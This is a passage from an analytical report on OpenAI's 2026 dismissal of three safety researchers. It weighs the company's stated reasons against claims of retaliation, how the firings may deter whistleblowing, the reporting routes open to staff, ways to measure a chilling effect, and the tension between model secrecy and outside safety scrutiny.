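| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and top executives | The documents before and after he edited them, and what his managers had approved |
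| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She opened it by accident and told the executive within minutes | The mail system's logs, her requests to IT, and her message to the executive |

Wang's account is the most detailed. OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. After clicking on a sensitive one, she says, she reported it and asked IT again to remove her access.

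Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing. The company's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

#### OpenAI's side

OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October. It said of the dismissed researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged “breach of trust”* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

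OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including a number of clear violations. It gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, since publishing details could invade the former employees' privacy, reveal the information it wanted to protect, or weaken its position in a lawsuit. But without those details, outsiders can't check the company's account.

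#### What is agreed and what would decide the rest

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave their handling of information as its reason. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, so the dispute is about what he shared and how. Wang acknowledges that she opened the email. The three deny giving The Information its story and say they don't know who did. They also mention rumours that a board-level memo was shared, but say nobody at OpenAI ever accused them of sharing it.

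Wang's case should be the easiest to settle. Dismissal looks harsh if the mail logs show that she opened one sensitive message and reported it a few minutes later, but OpenAI's description of a pattern becomes much more convincing if she opened dozens over several weeks. The timestamps on her requests to IT would also help, since a request made before the incident would be hard to explain as an excuse.

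The other two cases depend more on judgement. Someone would have to decide whether a summary Balesni had edited still gave away a design, or whether a message from Korbak told METR more than it needed for the investigation. That person would have to apply the policies in force when Balesni and Korbak sent the messages, because Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.

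Even if all three broke a rule, OpenAI could still have retaliated against them. Comparing them with employees who broke the same rules but had not pushed for outside scrutiny or for limits on hard-to-monitor models would help show whether it did. If those employees got a warning, the company would have to explain why these three lost their jobs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 raised the same question. The blog post *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* relays his claim that the official reason was mainly that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. He also says OpenAI told him that his memo to the board about security was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. If his account is right, sharing the document and writing the memo both contributed to his dismissal, so looking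 for a single reason would miss one of them.

Timing is only weak evidence about the 2026 dismissals. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and co-writers Alex Turner and Amber Scorah point out that OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised outside scrutiny, two days before news of the dismissals broke. They find the contrast damning, but OpenAI had been looking for a leaker since September, so the dates may be a coincidence.

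OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The researchers could publish their own copies of some messages, but that might break their confidentiality obligations and appear to prove the company's point. A court could order disclosure if any of the researchers sued. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies to which they addressed the letter, could act sooner. It could ask an outside lawyer to read the logs and messages and publish a conclusion that leaves out confidential information.

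### How staff might respond

Korbak and others say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They had left the company about a week earlier and have an obvious interest in the claim, so it is weak evidence of what current staff feel. The claim is still plausible, whichever side is right about the dismissals. Staff know that three safety researchers lost their jobs over contact with outsiders or an email, but they don't know which action broke the rules. Employees who can't tell what the rule is may avoid anything that might break it.

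OpenAI's employees seem unlikely to fall completely silent, since they have often criticised the company. Before the dismissals, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to the letter. That is perhaps a tenth of the workforce. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described its security lapses in the November Reuters story, although some of them may have talked to Reuters before October.

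However, signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues takes much less courage than filing a report that only a dozen people could have written. Fear of exposure should therefore suppress specific reports more than general criticism. A company could receive many complaints about rushing and still never learn about a specific problem such as the empty folder.

Even people who do come forward are likely to make vaguer reports. If the company then closes more cases for lack of information, staff may conclude that reporting is pointless, even if nobody has suffered retaliation.

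#### Leaking to the press

A frightened employee may well trust a journalist more than a hotline. The journalist has a professional reason to protect a source, and can combine several people's accounts so that no single one stands out. But this route is usually slower. In a September 2025 Business Insider article, more than 30 xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. According to AIWI's summary, xAI had filed no reports with the national clearinghouse for such material in all of 2024. An effective internal report might have fixed the problem many months earlier.

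It isn't clear that fear sent them to the press. In another of AIWI's cases, former staff said that safety teams at X and xAI had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce such material. If so, the problem was that the company didn't act on the warnings, and better encryption on the hotline would have made no difference. A developer that wants fewer leaks needs to know whether its staff fear exposure, which calls for a safer channel, or expect to be ignored, in which case they need to see that reporting gets results.

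OpenAI's reported use of a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers could also either encourage or discourage internal reporting. Some people may decide that talking to the press is now too dangerous and return to the internal channel. Others may tell nobody, reasoning that a company willing to search everyone's messages over a news article would do the same over an internal report.

#### Going to a regulator sooner

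Employees could also go to a regulator before telling the company. In AIWI's named cases, most people had reported internally first, but several of those cases predate any official channel for AI concerns. The European AI Office's reporting tool opened in November 2025, and California's new protections began in January 2026, so an engineer can now make the first report outside the employer's systems.

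Reporting to regulators earlier could improve safety, since a regulator can compel answers and has less reason than the company to protect a release date. It may work badly for small problems that a colleague could have fixed in an afternoon. The regulator also has to contact the company eventually, and the manager can then start looking for the source. For the skipped test, with the release days away, it might be best to report to the company and a regulator at the same time, if a lawyer confirms that the law protects both reports.

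Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, wrote in 2024 that OpenAI deserved credit for dropping its ban on criticism, but that staff might still expect the company to fire them and sue for damages if they disclosed something. That fear applies to any route outside the company. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

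### How to measure a deterrent effect

OpenAI is best placed to find out whether the dismissals frightened its staff, because it has the hotline's records. It could check how the number of safety reports, the share made anonymously, and the amount of checkable detail in them changed after October 2026. Fear should increase the anonymous share and reduce the detail, even if the total stays the same.

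The total number of reports alone would be a poor guide in the short run. If a company usually gets ten reports a quarter, it would get five or fewer by chance about 7% of the time, so a single bad quarter proves little. Getting only 20 reports in a year instead of the usual 40 would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time, but by then the company would have missed a year of warnings.

Researchers would also want a comparison with companies that had no such event. Anthropic would be a bad choice, because Cathedral's intrusion happened in the same month and gave Anthropic's staff a separate reason to worry about stolen records. Google DeepMind or Meta might be better, but people there read the same news. If OpenAI's dismissals frightened them too, the comparison would understate the effect.

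Hotline vendors could run a larger study. NAVEX supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's work on lawsuits, and its 4,052 clients must include some whose dismissal of an employee made the news. A researcher could compare how reporting changed at those employers after the news with how it changed at similar employers. Researchers could also study the theft of P3's tips, since thousands of programmes learned of that breach at about the same time. They would have to leave out any programme that closed its tip line or told people not to use it, because the drop in tips there wouldn't be due to fear.

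A survey is the only practical way to learn about staff who never report. It should ask AI company employees whether they noticed a safety problem in the past year, whom they told, how long they waited, and what they left out. It should also ask those who told nobody whether they feared exposure or expected nothing to happen. An outside organisation should run it, preferably with scrambled answers, because people who distrust their employer's hotline are unlikely to trust its questionnaire. Repeating the survey every year would show whether a breach or a dismissal had changed the answers, if the first round came before the event.

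### Secrecy and model security

OpenAI has a serious argument for strict rules on information, even if it applied them unfairly to these three. A model's design may be worth billions of dollars, and foreign intelligence services want it. Once an employee sends it to an outside expert's phone, its secrecy depends on how well the expert protects the phone. The company can't check what somebody shared in an encrypted chat without seeing the chat. If every researcher could decide alone which details were harmless, a single bad judgement could give away a secret permanently.

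Insiders can also be a real threat. One example is the engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer was arrested on 9 October, more than a week after news of the researchers' dismissals, so the arrest can't have prompted them, although Free Press Journal describes the dismissals as following it. Many people who worry about AI safety also want tighter security, as Aschenbrenner and Reuters' sources did.

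The dismissed researchers themselves provide a good argument for secrecy. They say The Information's article undermined their work on an agreement between companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. They don't explain how, but companies may negotiate less openly if they expect to read the details in the news. If so, the leak made it harder to reduce the danger it was probably meant to warn the public about.

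But secrecy can also hide dangers from people who could act on them. Koch and the other two writers say that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". All three writers have a stake in the argument because they help AI whistleblowers, but their examples are a reasonable argument against leaving disclosure entirely to the company.

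The conflict is smaller than it looks for most reports. Reporting that a promised test never ran doesn't require the engineer to reveal anything about how the model works. But warning that a new design is harder to monitor may require explaining the design. Companies could let staff take the first kind of fact to any regulator or approved evaluator without permission. They could require the second kind to go to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and stores the material securely.

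Korbak and colleagues similarly urge OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the security team concentrate on real violations. The rules should name the approved evaluators, list what staff may share with each, and set a deadline for answering requests to share more. Without a deadline, a manager could block a warning by never replying.

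Monitoring staff contact with evaluators would also create another log that could identify a reporter. If the engineer writes to METR through an official address that managers can read, the managers will know who prompted METR's question about the empty folder. Evaluators could instead run their own confidential inbox and mix questions prompted by staff with routine ones.

Independent evaluators could also find some problems without anyone reporting them. In September 2026, Altman said it was "a great idea" to give such evaluators "employee-like access", and the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to follow through. An evaluator with that access could open the results folder for every promised test before each release. The engineer would then never have had to fill in the form, and the manager would have no reason to suspect the engineer.
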